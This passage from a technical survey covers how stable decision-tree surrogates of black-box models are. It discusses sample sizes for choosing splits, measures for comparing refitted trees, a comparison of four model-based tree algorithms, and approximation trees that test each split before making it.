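Lu and Lee prove a much more favourable convergence rate for surrogates, 1/n, whether the labels are numbers or classes. The proof assumes inputs drawn uniformly over the feature's range, a greedy search and a single best threshold. For a feature that runs from a to b, their approximate 95% interval extends 3(b − a)/(2(n − 1)) on either side of the estimate. On a scale from 0 to 1, 10,000 inputs would fix the threshold to within ±0.00015, about 200 times as precise as the ±0.032 for the debt score. The earlier version of their paper turns this into a sample-size formula, n = 3(b − a)/(2d), where d is the desired precision. For ±0.01, it gives 150 inputs, compared with 330,000 from the cube-root calculation.

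The two results differ because of noise from the features left out of the split. Lu and Lee average the teacher's output over those features and remark that the greedy search does this implicitly. That is true with unlimited inputs, but in a finite pseudo-sample the labels still vary at a fixed debt score because u varies.

Banerjee and McKeague's theorem covers this case, although they don't discuss teachers. It requires independent observations and a label variance that is positive and changes smoothly near the threshold. The variance can come from measurement error or from features that the split leaves out. So when a network has several relevant features, its surrogate's split should converge at the slower n^(−1/3) rate wherever the averaged response is smooth. Lu and Lee's rate would still apply where the response has a real jump.

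Even a network with only one feature may not reach the 1/n rate. In their proof, Lu and Lee weight each input by its distance from the previous one, as in numerical integration, whereas CART weights all inputs equally. If the network's output is simply x, CART puts the threshold halfway between the averages of the two groups, and those averages have sampling errors of order n^(−1/2). For 10,000 evenly spread inputs, the threshold's standard deviation is 0.0029, so an interval of ±0.00015 would contain the best threshold about 4% of the time. Lu and Lee found coverage close to 95% in a numerical check, but they used a step function, for which the threshold always falls between the two inputs on either side of the jump.

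The theorems also take the choice of feature as given and assume that one threshold is best. Lu and Lee use the term split oscillation for the case where more than one is best. The best thresholds may be several separate points or fill a whole interval, and if the search picks among them at random, refits are spread evenly over the set. In a simple example from Banerjee and McKeague, the thresholds −0.71 and 0.71 are equally good for the function x² on the interval from −1 to 1, so refits keep alternating between them however large the sample is.

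In their 2025 paper, Lu and Lee argue that ties are rare in practice because two splits almost never have exactly the same numerical score, and that either split is a reasonable choice if they do. But splits with the same true score can still have different estimated scores, so the split chosen may change from one pseudo-sample to the next. Effects that are high at both ends of a feature's range and low in the middle are common enough, and unless they are exactly symmetric, they produce near ties. The rule 2z²σ²/d² gives the number of inputs needed in these cases.

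### What the type of label costs

Drawing labels adds variance p(1 − p), which can have a large effect on the choice of feature. In the loan network with A and B, applicants who have one feature without the other contribute about 0.45 to the difference in gains, up or down, with soft labels and about 0.97 with drawn labels. This raises σ from 0.20 to 0.44 and the number of inputs needed for a 5% risk from 54,000 to about 258,000.

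Some teachers return only a sampled answer and no probabilities. An analyst could draw ten labels for each input and average them, which would reduce the requirement to 75,000 inputs but take 750,000 queries. For a fixed number of queries, it is better to use each one on a new input, because this reduces the error from both label noise and variation among applicants.

Hard labels add no random noise, but they change the gains. The network's most likely class is "default" for everyone with both A and B, for people with just one of them only if their income is low, and for nobody with neither. A and B are then interchangeable, and each has a gain of exactly 0.32. The soft-label gap of 0.002 came from small differences in probability, such as 0.73 against 0.72, which hard labels erase. A and B therefore tie exactly at the root, however many inputs are sampled. In other networks, hard labels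 could instead widen the gap.

The error in a threshold is proportional to σ^(2/3) when the average response stays the same. In the debt-score example, drawing labels multiplies the variance at the threshold by 27, which makes the spread three times as wide. Hard labels also multiply the variance by 27, but they steepen the response, which offsets most of the increase in spread.

| Labels | Where 95% of thresholds fall with 10,000 inputs |
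|---|---|
| Soft | 0.5 ± 0.032 |
| Hard | 0.5 ± 0.040 |
| Drawn | 0.5 ± 0.096 |

Matching the precision of soft labels takes about twice as many inputs with hard labels and 27 times as many with drawn labels. Soft labels give the most stable splits in both examples.

### Why guarantees of fidelity need fewer samples

Guarantees about predictions are much cheaper. In the "probably approximately correct" (PAC) framework, the aim is a surrogate that, with probability at least 1 − δ, disagrees with the teacher on no more than a share ε of inputs. Suppose the analyst chooses from a finite set of H trees and finds one that matches the teacher on all m sampled inputs. A tree that disagrees with the teacher on more than a share ε of the population would pass this test with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is less than e^(−εm). Adding this up over all H trees gives the classical requirement

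m ≥ (1/ε) ln(H/δ).

With ten yes-or-no features, there are 12,960 full two-level trees with a class at each leaf. The formula gives 250 inputs for 95% fidelity with 95% confidence, compared with 54,000 for a stable choice between A and B. The fidelity guarantee needs far fewer inputs because it holds for every tree that passes the test, so the analyst doesn't have to establish which one is best.

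Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers*, extend this kind of bound to trees that misclassify up to k of the sampled inputs. They fitted trees to BERT-based language models to show which occupations the models associate with gender. The printed bound is somewhat too small because one step in the proof treats ε⁰, which is 1, as no larger than ε. With k = 0, this leaves an extra factor of ε inside the logarithm.

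The larger limitation is the stated assumption that some tree in the set reproduces the teacher exactly. Small trees seldom do this for real networks. Even for the loan network, the best two-level trees match only 90% of the hard labels.

A fidelity guarantee gives some functional stability. If two refits each disagree with the network on at most 5% of inputs, they disagree with each other on at most 10%. The two-level loan trees differ as much as their error rates allow, since each is wrong about a different 10% of applicants and they disagree on 20%. But a fidelity guarantee doesn't limit structural differences. Three-level loan trees that begin with missed payments, card debt or income all reproduce the network, so all three satisfy any fidelity guarantee.

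## Measuring how much trees and rule sets differ between refits

A fidelity guarantee does not determine the surrogate's structure, so measuring how stable the structure is requires refitting the surrogate several times and comparing the results. There is no standard way to compare them. *Stability via resampling* (2024) proves guarantees for procedures with numerical outputs but calls the definition of stability for discrete outputs an important open question.

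Two pairs of loan trees show how much the choice of measure matters. The missed-payment tree and the card-debt tree have different roots but both split on income at the second level, and they classify 20% of applicants differently. The debt-first tree and the income-first tree apply the same two tests in opposite orders and make the same prediction for every applicant.

### Counting distinct structures

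The simplest method is to count how many different structures appear across refits and how often the most common one appears. Zhou, Xu and Hooker fitted 100 three-level trees to one fixed random forest trained on mammography records, using 1,000 new synthetic inputs for each tree. They ignored thresholds when comparing structures. The most common structure appeared in 44% of refits, and the next three in 20%, 18% and 9%.

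The share of the commonest structure says nothing about the rest. If 50 of 100 refits are identical, the other 50 could all share a second structure or could each be unique. Entropy separates these cases. If s₁, s₂, … are the shares of the structures, then

H = −(s₁ log₂ s₁ + s₂ log₂ s₂ + …).

H is zero when all refits are identical. It is 1 bit when two structures each appear in half the refits, and 3.8 bits when one structure appears in half and each remaining refit has a unique structure. Raising 2 to the power H gives the equivalent number of equally common structures, which is 2 for 1 bit and 14 for 3.8 bits. For the mammography trees, H is between 2.1 and 2.3 bits, equivalent to about four to five equally common structures. The exact value depends on how the remaining 9% of refits divide among structures.

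The number of distinct structures is the least useful of these figures, because it keeps growing as further refits produce rare trees. Entropy also depends on the number of refits, though less strongly, since 100 refits can't give more than 6.6 bits.

In all three figures, a small difference also counts as much as a large one. The two most common mammography trees differ in only one of their seven splits, at the bottom, where one splits on whether the patient is aged 30 to 45 and the other on whether the patient is aged 45 to 60. The third most common tree divides the patients exactly as the most common one does. It splits on the mass's margin before its shape instead of after, then applies the same third split to the same patients, and the thresholds can't differ because every feature is yes-or-no. Counting these two trees as one raises the top share from 44% to 62%. The fourth tree reorders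 the second in the same way, so the four most common structures divide the patients in only two ways.

### Matching nodes, features and rules

A less strict measure is the fraction of nodes that match. Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from one random forest for diabetes risk, compared the nodes in corresponding positions and averaged the fraction over all pairs of trees. Two nodes matched only if they had the same feature and threshold.

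The missed-payment and card-debt trees match at two of three nodes, because both split on income at the second level. But the matching nodes receive different sets of applicants, since the roots send 20% of applicants to opposite sides. The debt-first and income-first trees match at neither of their two nodes, although they compute the same function.

An analyst can avoid the problem of order by recording only which features each tree uses. In *A Toolkit for Stability Assessment of Tree-Based Learners*, Philipp, Zeileis and Strobl (2016) recommend examining individual splits rather than the whole structure, because trees that look different can be equivalent. They resampled data on 1,317 *Titanic* passengers 500 times and grew a tree to predict survival on each resample, with no teacher network. Sex and ticket class appeared in every tree, age in 99%, fare in 92% and the number of siblings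 or spouses aboard in 79%. The port of embarkation was absent from the original tree but appeared in 56% of the resampled trees. They suggest that port sometimes served as a proxy for class, because most third-class passengers boarded at Southampton.

These frequencies don't show where the splits fall. Age was in nearly every *Titanic* tree, but its thresholds were scattered over the whole range of ages. Philipp and colleagues therefore also plot the thresholds. In a simulation with 500 noisy observations, the thresholds covered almost the whole range of the feature when the response was a straight line, but mostly fell at the step when it was a step function.

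For rule sets, a common measure is the Dice-Sørensen overlap, which is twice the number of shared rules divided by the total number of rules in both sets. Take the loan network's hard labels, which are "default" whenever at least two of missed payments, card debt and low income apply. Here are two rule sets that both reproduce them exactly:

```
Set 1                            Set 2
missed payment AND card debt     missed payment AND card debt
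missed payment AND low income    missed payment AND low income AND no card debt
card debt AND low income         card debt AND low income AND no missed payment
```

The two sets share one rule, so the overlap is 2 × 1 / 6 = 0.33. If one refit keeps only the first two rules of Set 1 and another keeps only the first and third, their overlap is higher, at 2 × 1 / 4 = 0.5, but they disagree on 10% of applicants. Under this measure, nearly identical rules count as different, and a rule that covers ten applicants counts as much as one that covers thousands.

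Overlap also ignores order, which makes it unsuitable for rule lists. When Zhou, Xu and Hooker fitted rule lists to the mammography forest, two of the most common lists, which appeared in 21% and 19% of refits, contained the same three conditions in different orders. Their overlap is 1, although the two lists may assign different risks to a patient who meets two of the conditions.

### Comparing regions and paths

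Each leaf covers a region of the input space, and two trees are similar if they group the inputs in similar ways. Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation*, measure this with the Rand index, which comes from research on clustering. They pass the same n inputs through both trees and look at every pair of inputs:

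Rand index = (n₁₁ + n₀₀) / (n(n − 1)/2),

where n₁₁ is the number of pairs that share a leaf in both trees and n₀₀ is the number that share a leaf in neither.

For the missed-payment and card-debt trees, 17% of pairs of applicants share a leaf in both trees and 67% share one in neither, so the index is 0.84. Two unrelated trees with four equal leaves would score 0.625, so 0.84 shows less agreement than it seems to. With 16 equal leaves, unrelated trees would score 0.88, because any large tree puts most pairs of inputs in different leaves. Herbinger and colleagues therefore compare only trees with the same number of leaves. The debt-first and income-first trees score 0.75 because they draw different boundaries among applicants who will all repay, and the index doesn't depend on what the leaves predict.

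Bertsimas and Digalakis include the predictions. They represent a tree as a set of paths, one per leaf, and record the range of each feature that a path allows and the class it predicts. If one path allows a numerical feature to run from l to u and the other from l′ to u′, the feature adds

(|u − u′| + |l − l′|) / (2 × the feature's full range)

to the distance between the paths. A categorical feature adds the share of its categories that only one of the paths allows, and a difference in class adds a constant λ. A program then pairs up the paths of the two trees so that the total is as small as possible, with an extra charge for any path left over. Dividing by 2^D(2D + λ), the most that two trees of depth D can differ, turns the result into a percentage. Setting λ to 2D gives classes and feature ranges equal weight.

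Each path in the missed-payment tree restricts missed payments where its partner restricts card debt. These two restrictions add 0.5 each, so the four pairs of paths total 4 out of a maximum of 32, a distance of 12.5%. If the program stores yes-or-no features as 0 and 1, the formula for numerical features applies and the distance is half as large. The debt-first and income-first trees are 1.7% apart if debt ratios run from 0 to 1 and incomes from 0 to 100,000. Trees with identical paths, such as the reordered mammography trees, are at distance zero.

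The percentages look small even for very different trees. On sarcoma data, with no teacher, a tree with four levels and five features was 11.2% away from its replacement, fitted after more data arrived, which had two levels and two features. When Bertsimas and Digalakis randomly moved every threshold in a tree by up to 100%, the average distance was 12.5%. The distance also depends on the maximum depth the analyst allows. If the loan analyst had allowed a third level that neither tree used, the distance between the two loan trees would have been 4.2% instead of 12.5%.

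One earlier measure they review is edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one tree into the other. The missed-payment tree becomes the card-debt tree with one change, at the root, while the debt-first tree needs two changes to become the income-first tree. Other earlier methods estimate how often a random input falls into equivalent regions of both trees. If only identical regions count as equivalent, this never happens for the missed-payment and card-debt trees, and it happens 25% of the time for the debt-first and income-first trees, which share only the "default" leaf.

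### Agreement of predictions

Turney (1995), in *Bias and the Quantification of Stability*, rejected structural measures because they count logically equivalent trees as different when the trees are written differently. His interest in stability came from manufacturing, where engineers used trees to find the causes of low yield. The engineers lost confidence in the trees when new batches of data produced radically different ones, even if they were accurate. He defined the agreement of two classifiers as the probability that they give the same class to a random input, and the stability of a procedure as the expected agreement between two fits to separate samples.

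How often two trees agree depends heavily on the distribution of the random inputs. On real applicants, the missed-payment and card-debt trees agree 80% of the time because the two features usually go together. Turney prefers inputs drawn uniformly from all possible combinations, which removes this correlation. The two trees then agree only 50% of the time, the rate expected by chance. Uniform inputs therefore show that the trees rely on different features, which an auditor needs to know. However, many of these inputs may describe impossible applicants, for whom the network's output has no practical importance, so it makes sense to report agreement on both distributions.

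Agreement between two trees is easy to estimate, because the standard error with n inputs is at most 0.5/√n, or half a percentage point with 10,000 inputs. The number of refits limits the precision of the stability estimate more, because with m independent pairs of refits its standard error can be as large as 0.5/√m, or 16 percentage points with ten pairs.

*Stability Assessment of Statistical Learning Methods* (Philipp, Strobl and colleagues, 2023) documents an R package that implements a general framework from 2018 for comparing predictions between fits. One of its measures, Cohen's kappa, corrects agreement for chance. The missed-payment and card-debt trees agree on 80% of predictions, and 50% agreement is expected by chance, so kappa is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6. Other measures compare predicted probabilities instead of classes. With two classes, the total variation distance is the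 absolute difference between the two trees' predicted probabilities of default. It averages 0.10 for these trees, giving a similarity of 0.90.

An average can hide occasional large differences between fits. In an example from the package's help page, *Stability Assessment for Results from Supervised Statistical Learning*, two programs fitted trees directly to measurements of iris flowers. Their median similarities between fits were almost the same, at 0.957 and 0.954, but in the least similar 5% of pairs, similarity was below 0.881 for one and below 0.846 for the other.

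High agreement doesn't make a surrogate good, since a procedure with a constant output is perfectly stable, as Turney points out. Agreement also can't show whether a reader would find the same explanation in two trees.

### How the definition changes the verdict

| Measure | Missed-payment and card-debt trees | Debt-first and income-first trees |
|---|---|---|
| Same feature at every node | No | No |
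| Matching nodes | 2 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| Edit distance | 1 | 2 |
| Rand index | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Path distance | 12.5% | 1.7% |
| Agreement on applicants | 80% | 100% |
| Agreement on uniform inputs | 50% | 100% |

The missed-payment and card-debt trees are the more similar pair when measured by matching nodes, edit distance or the Rand index, even though they disagree about applicants and the other pair does not. Path distance and agreement give the opposite ranking. An analyst who only wants to replace the network should use agreement. One who wants to explain it also needs a structural measure, preferably one that gives reordered trees the same score as identical ones.

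The rule for matching thresholds can change the result just as much. For the network whose probability of default depends on a debt score between 0 and 1, every refit with 10,000 inputs and soft labels splits on the debt score first, so the root is perfectly stable if only the feature counts. If the threshold must match exactly, almost no two refits agree, because the score is continuous. About a third of pairs match if thresholds within 0.01 of each other count as equal, and about 97% match with a tolerance of 0.05. The tolerance should reflect what matters to the reader. A difference of 0.01 in a debt score may be trivial, but a small shift in a blood-pressure threshold could change who gets treatment.

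Deeper trees match exactly less often, even when their individual splits are no less reliable. If each split is 95% likely to recur, the structure of a full three-level tree has a 70% chance of recurring, compared with 46% for four levels and 20% for five. Exact-match rates are therefore a poor way to judge whether a three-level or a five-level surrogate has more reliable splits.

### A comparison of four tree algorithms

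Herbinger and colleagues compared the stability of four algorithms that build model-based trees as surrogates. These trees have a linear model in each leaf instead of a constant. The linear models should capture the effects of individual features, so the tree needs splits only for interactions.

SLIM tries every possible split and takes the one that most reduces the squared error. GUIDE, MOB and CTree first choose a feature with a statistical test, then look for a threshold. GUIDE tests whether the signs of the linear model's errors are related to a feature, MOB tests whether the model's coefficients change with the feature, and CTree tests for a linear association between the feature and the model's scores, which measure how each input would change the coefficients. SLIM and GUIDE stop when the best split improves the fit by less than a fraction γ. MOB and CTree stop when the test is not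 significant at level α.

One teacher was a linear or additive model that already contained the right interactions. The other was XGBoost, an ensemble of trees built in sequence, also restricted to the right interactions. Neither was a neural network. The simulated data came from three scenarios. In the smooth scenario, two numerical features interact through their product. In the categorical scenario, the effect of a numerical feature changes abruptly between four subgroups, so a tree with four leaves can describe the function fully. The mixed scenario combines both kinds of interaction.

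The researchers ran each setting 100 times, with 1,000 training and 500 test observations, at most six levels and at least 50 observations per node. They measured stability by the range of leaf counts and by the Rand index for those of the 4,950 pairs of trees that had equal numbers of leaves. Every run drew new data and apparently refitted the teacher too, so the results mix surrogate-fitting variance with variation between teachers. With γ and α both at 0.05, the mean and range of the leaf counts were as follows:

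| Scenario | Teacher | SLIM | GUIDE | MOB | CTree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth | Linear | 15.7 (14–16) | 15.8 (14–16) | 15.8 (14–16) | 15.2 (13–17) |
| Smooth | XGBoost | 14.3 (8–17) | 14.2 (8–17) | 12.9 (11–15) | 14.1 (11–17) |
| Categorical | Additive | 8.6 (4–16) | 6.1 (4–13) | 14.9 (13–16) | 14.9 (13–16) |
| Categorical | XGBoost | 4 (4–4) | 4 (4–4) | 14.6 (13–16) | 13.5 (10–16) |
| Mixed | Linear | 14.8 (12–16) | 14.4 (12–16) | 15.0 (13–17) | 15.1 (13–17) |
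| Mixed | XGBoost | 14.8 (12–17) | 14.5 (12–17) | 14.9 (13–17) | 15.1 (13–17) |

In the smooth scenario with an XGBoost teacher, all four algorithms explained about 99% of the variance in the teacher's test predictions. Among the smaller trees, MOB and CTree had higher Rand indices than SLIM and GUIDE. This advantage shrank as the trees grew and did not appear with the linear teacher. In the mixed scenario, MOB and CTree also had higher Rand indices on average, but SLIM and GUIDE had slightly better fidelity for their size.

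SLIM and GUIDE did better in the categorical scenario. With XGBoost as the teacher, they produced trees with four leaves in every run and explained 98.7% of the variance, compared with 97.7% for MOB and 95.6% for CTree. MOB and CTree mostly split on the numerical feature whose effect varied, rather than on the features that defined the subgroups, so they needed many more leaves.

With the additive teacher, however, SLIM's trees had between 4 and 16 leaves. A likely reason is that the improvement from further splits was close to γ, which made the choice between stopping and splitting another near tie. γ also had a large effect in the smooth scenario with XGBoost, where raising it from 0.05 to 0.10 cut SLIM's average from 14.3 leaves to 7.3 and widened the range to 2–14.

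The type of model in the leaves also affects how much the number of leaves varies. In another simulation, with curved effects and an XGBoost teacher, SLIM trees with linear leaves had between 2 and 33 leaves, and 61% of their splits served only to approximate curves. Trees with flexible curves (splines) in the leaves had between 1 and 3 leaves.

Another experiment compared surrogates with trees trained directly on noisy data that included irrelevant features. In 250 runs with a linear teacher, no surrogate split on an irrelevant feature. Among the trees trained directly on the data, 10% of GUIDE trees and 7% of SLIM trees did, but no MOB or CTree trees did. The linear teacher's predictions barely depend on the irrelevant features, though a neural network's might depend on them more.

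Herbinger and colleagues recommend SLIM and GUIDE for finding subgroups, especially when categorical features with few values interact with numerical ones. For smooth interactions they recommend MOB and CTree, but warn that the trees may need so many leaves that an additive model with a few interaction terms would be easier to read. They also recommend MOB when the analyst knows in advance which features belong in the linear models and which should define the splits.

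The evidence that MOB and CTree are more stable is limited, because the Rand comparison leaves out every pair of trees with different numbers of leaves, and those pairs may well be the least alike. It also ignores the coefficients in the leaves, so two trees could have the same regions but attribute the predictions within them to different features.

### What to report

A stability figure is hard to interpret without the number of refits behind it. A share of 44% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points if it comes from 100 refits, and about 31 if it comes from ten. Ten refits give 45 pairs, but many of these pairs share a refit, so they carry much less information than 45 independent pairs. Even if 100 refits all have the same structure, the chance that the next one differs could be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence.

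The report should also state whether the pseudo-sample, the network or both changed between refits. Resampling one existing data set is a separate case because the resamples overlap, which tends to make the fits more alike than fits to separate samples. In the iris example, two resamples of 150 flowers had about 60 flowers in common.

Readers also need the definition of equality, including whether thresholds count, with what tolerance, and whether reordered trees count as the same. They need the depth limit and the range of leaf counts, because small trees match more easily. They need the surrogate's fidelity to the network, because a surrogate can be stable and wrong. Both fidelity and agreement depend on the input distribution, so the report must state it.

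For the loan network, this report could be sufficient: "We fitted 100 two-level trees to one fixed network, each with 1,000 fresh inputs and soft labels. The most common tree structure, ignoring thresholds, appeared in 62% of refits. On average, two refits gave the same class to 91% of applicants and to 76% of inputs drawn uniformly. Each tree matched the network's class for 90% of applicants."

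## Testing each split before making it

Zhou, Zhou and Hooker build the sample-size calculation into the tree-building algorithm. Before each split, the algorithm estimates the chance that a new pseudo-sample would lead to a different split. If that chance is too high, it draws more inputs and tests again. They call the result an approximation tree. The test works with any teacher that outputs class probabilities, but nearly all the evidence for it comes from random-forest teachers.

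### The algorithm

At each node, the approximation tree takes the original training rows that reach the node and considers only the midpoints between neighbouring values in those rows as candidate splits. An ordinary tree program would try every threshold between neighbouring values in the pseudo-sample. Using the original rows keeps the list of candidates the same in every refit, so each candidate is a fixed split for the test, and numerical thresholds can match exactly between refits.

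The algorithm then generates inputs for the node by perturbing copies of the same training rows. It discards any input that the perturbation pushed across a split higher in the tree. The teacher labels the remaining inputs with its class probabilities.

Next, the algorithm finds the candidate split with the highest estimated gain. For each other candidate, it calculates the chance of a higher estimated gain than the leading candidate's in a new pseudo-sample of the same size, using the same normal approximation as the sample-size rule. It then adds up these chances. The sum is at least as large as the chance that any of the other candidates would have a higher estimated gain than the leading one, however strongly the candidates are correlated. If the sum is below a chosen limit α, the algorithm makes the leading split.

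Otherwise it enlarges the sample from n to

n′ = n × (z_α / z_p)²,

where p is the current estimated risk, and z_p is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability p. The formula assumes that the observed gap will stay the same as the sample grows. Since the gap usually changes, the algorithm may need several rounds.

In this invented run for the root of the loan network, missed payments (A) have a true gain 0.002 higher than card debt (B). The limit α is 5%. Income's gain is so much lower that it adds practically nothing to the risk.

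| Inputs so far | Observed lead of A over B | Estimated risk | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0045 | 31% | Enlarge to 10,700 |
| 10,700 | 0.0025 | 18% | Enlarge to 34,600 |
| 34,600 | 0.0021 | 8% | Enlarge to 49,100 |
| 49,100 | 0.0022 | 4% | Split on A |

The analyst also sets a cap on the number of inputs per node. If the sample reaches the cap before the risk falls below α, the algorithm makes the split that scores best at that point. It then repeats the procedure in each child until the tree reaches its maximum depth. For random forests, Zhou, Zhou and Hooker add a separate rule that indicates when further splits would only describe noise in the forest's training data.

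### The variance of a difference in Gini gains

The estimated risk depends on how much the difference between two gains varies from one pseudo-sample to another. For each side of a split and each class, the program first adds up that class's probability over the inputs on that side and divides by n. With K classes and two competing splits, this gives 4K averages. By the central limit theorem, these averages are jointly normal in large samples, with a covariance matrix Σ/n that the program can estimate from the pseudo-sample.

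Because Gini impurity squares these averages, the calculation also needs the delta method, which replaces the curved function with its tangent at the true values. This is accurate once the averages are close to those values. Let v be the list of slopes of the difference in gains with respect to the 4K averages. The estimated difference is then approximately normal around the true one, with variance

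vᵀΣv / n.

For two classes, the full calculation reduces to the earlier per-input formula for A and B, which gives the loan network's σ of 0.2.

The published derivation differs from the full calculation only in treating the share of inputs on each side of a split as known, although this share also varies between pseudo-samples. For the loan network, this simplification hardly changes σ. When one class is rare, it usually overestimates the noise, so the algorithm draws more inputs than it needs.

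The printed formula for the slopes also has an error with the opposite effect. It omits a division by those same shares, which halves the estimated standard deviation when both splits divide the node in half. A program that followed the formula would need only about 13,500 inputs, instead of 54,000, to accept a gap of 0.002 at the root of the loan tree. With 13,500 inputs, the correct estimate of the risk is 21%, not 5%. Anyone who implements the test should derive the slopes again or check the estimated variance against repeated pseudo-samples.

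### Results with random-forest teachers

Zhou, Zhou and Hooker first tried the method on a simulated problem that a small tree could almost describe exactly. It had five features, and the probability of the positive class mostly jumped at fixed thresholds. They trained a forest of 100 trees on 1,000 cases, kept it fixed and fitted 100 five-layer approximation trees to it, with α at 10%. Raising the cap on inputs per node from 10,000 to 100,000 and then to a million made the structure steadily more stable, and at a million all 100 approximation trees had the same structure. They infer that even on a problem designed to suit a tree, some nodes needed about a million inputs, a thousand times the size of the training set.

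They then trained a forest of 200 trees on each of eight real data sets. For every forest, they fitted 100 approximation trees with α at 10% and a cap of 500,000 inputs per node. They also fitted 100 baseline trees, which chose from the same candidate splits but used a single pseudo-sample, nine times the size of the training set, for the whole tree. All the trees had up to five levels of splits, and they counted two trees as the same only if every feature and threshold matched.

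| Data set | Baseline: distinct structures | Baseline: refits with the three most common | Approximation tree: distinct structures | Approximation tree: refits with the three most common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAD-MDD (depression screening) | 100 | 1, 1, 1 | 6 | 86, 5, 4 |
| Breast Cancer | 99 | 2, 1, 1 | 6 | 69, 15, 9 |
| Car | 70 | 7, 4, 3 | 41 | 13, 10, 9 |
| Climate Model | 100 | 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 86, 12, 1 |
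| Abalone | 93 | 4, 2, 2 | 14 | 26, 22, 15 |
| Cardiotocography | 100 | 1, 1, 1 | 9 | 68, 12, 5 |
| Red wine | 100 | 1, 1, 1 | 26 | 18, 15, 11 |
| White wine | 100 | 1, 1, 1 | 25 | 30, 28, 5 |

On five of the eight data sets, no two baseline trees were the same. The approximation trees were more stable on all eight, but the improvement varied widely. On four data sets, most refits produced the same structure, while on the other four the most common structure appeared in 30% of refits or fewer.

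The Car data set had the weakest result, although it has only six features. The likely reason is a tie in the data. Every car that seats only two people is rated unacceptable, and so is every car with low safety. Each group makes up a third of the cars, so the two features are equally good first splits in the full data set. A forest trained on part of the data will not reproduce the tie exactly, but it may come close.

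The comparison reflects the difference in sample size more than the effect of the test. For CAD-MDD, the baseline had 4,500 inputs, which leaves about 280 per node at the lowest level of splits. The approximation tree could use 500,000 at each of up to 31 nodes, or 15.5 million in total. Zhou, Zhou and Hooker acknowledge that a baseline with at least as many inputs at every node should behave similarly. The test makes it possible to use fewer inputs on easy splits and more on close ones. Measuring that benefit would require a comparison with trees that use a large fixed sample at every node.

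The two kinds of surrogate had nearly the same fidelity, agreeing with the forest on about 80% of cases, as did CART trees trained directly on the data. In the 2024 journal version, Zhou, Zhou and Hooker also varied the cap and found that this changed neither accuracy nor fidelity. The fidelity scores therefore did not reveal that the baseline's structure was almost entirely due to chance.

In the reoffending example, the approximation tree splits on race at one node, on its fourth level. The split applies to defendants aged 33 or younger with at least five prior offences. An auditor looking for racial bias would learn more from the share of refits that contain this split than from the share that reproduce the whole tree.

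### From one split to a whole tree

The limit α applies to each split separately, so the chance that at least one split changes grows with the number of splits. A full five-level tree has 31 splits. If each split recurs 95% of the time, the whole tree recurs only about 20% of the time (0.95³¹). With α at 10%, as in the experiments, the whole tree recurs about 4% of the time (0.9³¹).

Zhou, Zhou and Hooker make the 20% calculation themselves. Because most of their data sets did at least that well with the looser limit of 10%, they conclude that the test is conservative and that a cap of 500,000 is sufficient. The results don't quite support this, because the 20% figure assumes that every split only just passes the test. In a real tree, many splits have no close rival and recur almost every time, so the share can exceed 20% even if the test underestimates the risk at the few close splits.

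The calculation shows why a low share need not mean that the test has failed. If Car's trees have all 31 splits, a share of 13% for the most common structure implies that each split recurs about 94% of the time on average, which is above the 90% that the test aims for.

An analyst who wants 95% reliability for the whole tree can divide the 5% risk among the 31 splits, which leaves 0.16% for each. At a given gap, this takes about 3.2 times as many inputs, or 174,000 instead of 54,000 for the root of the loan tree. Zhou, Zhou and Hooker mention this kind of correction as a possible extension. It adds relatively little computation unless some splits are already near the cap.

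### Stopping when the gap looks large

A more basic problem is that the algorithm tests the same node repeatedly and stops as soon as the result is good enough. The normal approximation gives the correct risk for a sample size chosen in advance, but here the sample size depends on the data. The algorithm is more likely to stop when chance has made the gap look large.

For the loan network with 1,000 inputs and α at 5%, about 2.6% of pseudo-samples have a gap large enough to pass immediately, and in 16% of those, the split that passes is B, the worse one. The estimated risk is below 5% in all these cases, but the real chance that another 1,000 inputs would favour the other feature is about 41%.

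These early stops are rare, and they have little effect on the final tree when there is a real gap. B passes at the first test in 0.4% of fits. Most fits go on to tens of thousands of inputs, at which point B is very unlikely to pass. The factor of 2 in the sample-size rule also gives some protection against stopping too soon, because it raises the required lead from 1.645 to 2.33 standard deviations.

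Exact ties are harder to handle. The 2% chance that a tied pair passes by luck applies to every test, so the total risk grows with the number of tests. Without a cap on that number, one of the two splits would be certain to pass eventually. The algorithm would then report a risk below 5% for a choice that another refit has an even chance of reversing.

Amoukou, Mishra and Veloso (2026), in *Correcting Split Selection in Online Decision Trees via Anytime-Valid Inference*, make the same objection to trees that learn from data streams. These trees also keep testing as records arrive, while their guarantees assume a sample size fixed in advance. The researchers warn that repeated testing can drive the probability of an incorrect split towards one. The larger margins from Hoeffding's and McDiarmid's bounds don't remove the problem, because those bounds make the same assumption.

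Their solution is a test that remains valid no matter when it stops. It works like a series of bets that a proposed split will improve predictions. The bettor starts with one unit of money and stakes part of it on each new record, gaining if the split predicts that record better than the unsplit node and losing if it predicts worse. If the split never has an advantage, the chance that the bettor's wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. With α set to 5%, the program can therefore make the split as soon as the wealth reaches 20, however many times it has checked.

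On simulated data from a fixed tree with at most eight leaves, the standard stream tree made many more splits than the new method, and its accuracy repeatedly dropped. The new method stopped at eight leaves. It was much slower, taking about 5.2 milliseconds per record on one synthetic stream compared with 0.07 for the standard tree. These experiments had no teacher and did not measure whether refits had the same structure. The test compares making a split with not splitting, so a surrogate would need a version that compares two splits with each other.

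An analyst with a network can make a simpler check. After the algorithm chooses a split, the analyst draws several new pseudo-samples of the same size and counts how often the same split is chosen. Chance patterns in the first sample can't affect this count. Lu and Lee repeat the selection during fitting. At each node, they choose a split in each of many new pseudo-samples and keep the most frequent one.

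The algorithm can also underestimate the risk because of how it handles rivals. To save time, Zhou, Zhou and Hooker discard candidates that are clearly behind and add up the risks only for the rest. But their criterion can discard a candidate whose risk is just under α. If 20 rivals each had a 9% chance of winning and α were 10%, the algorithm could discard all 20 and report almost no risk, although their chances add up to 180%. The real risk would be lower than that sum suggests, because rivals often rise and fall together, but it could still be well above 10%. Keeping a running total of the discarded risks would fix this with almost no extra computation.

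### When the sample reaches the cap

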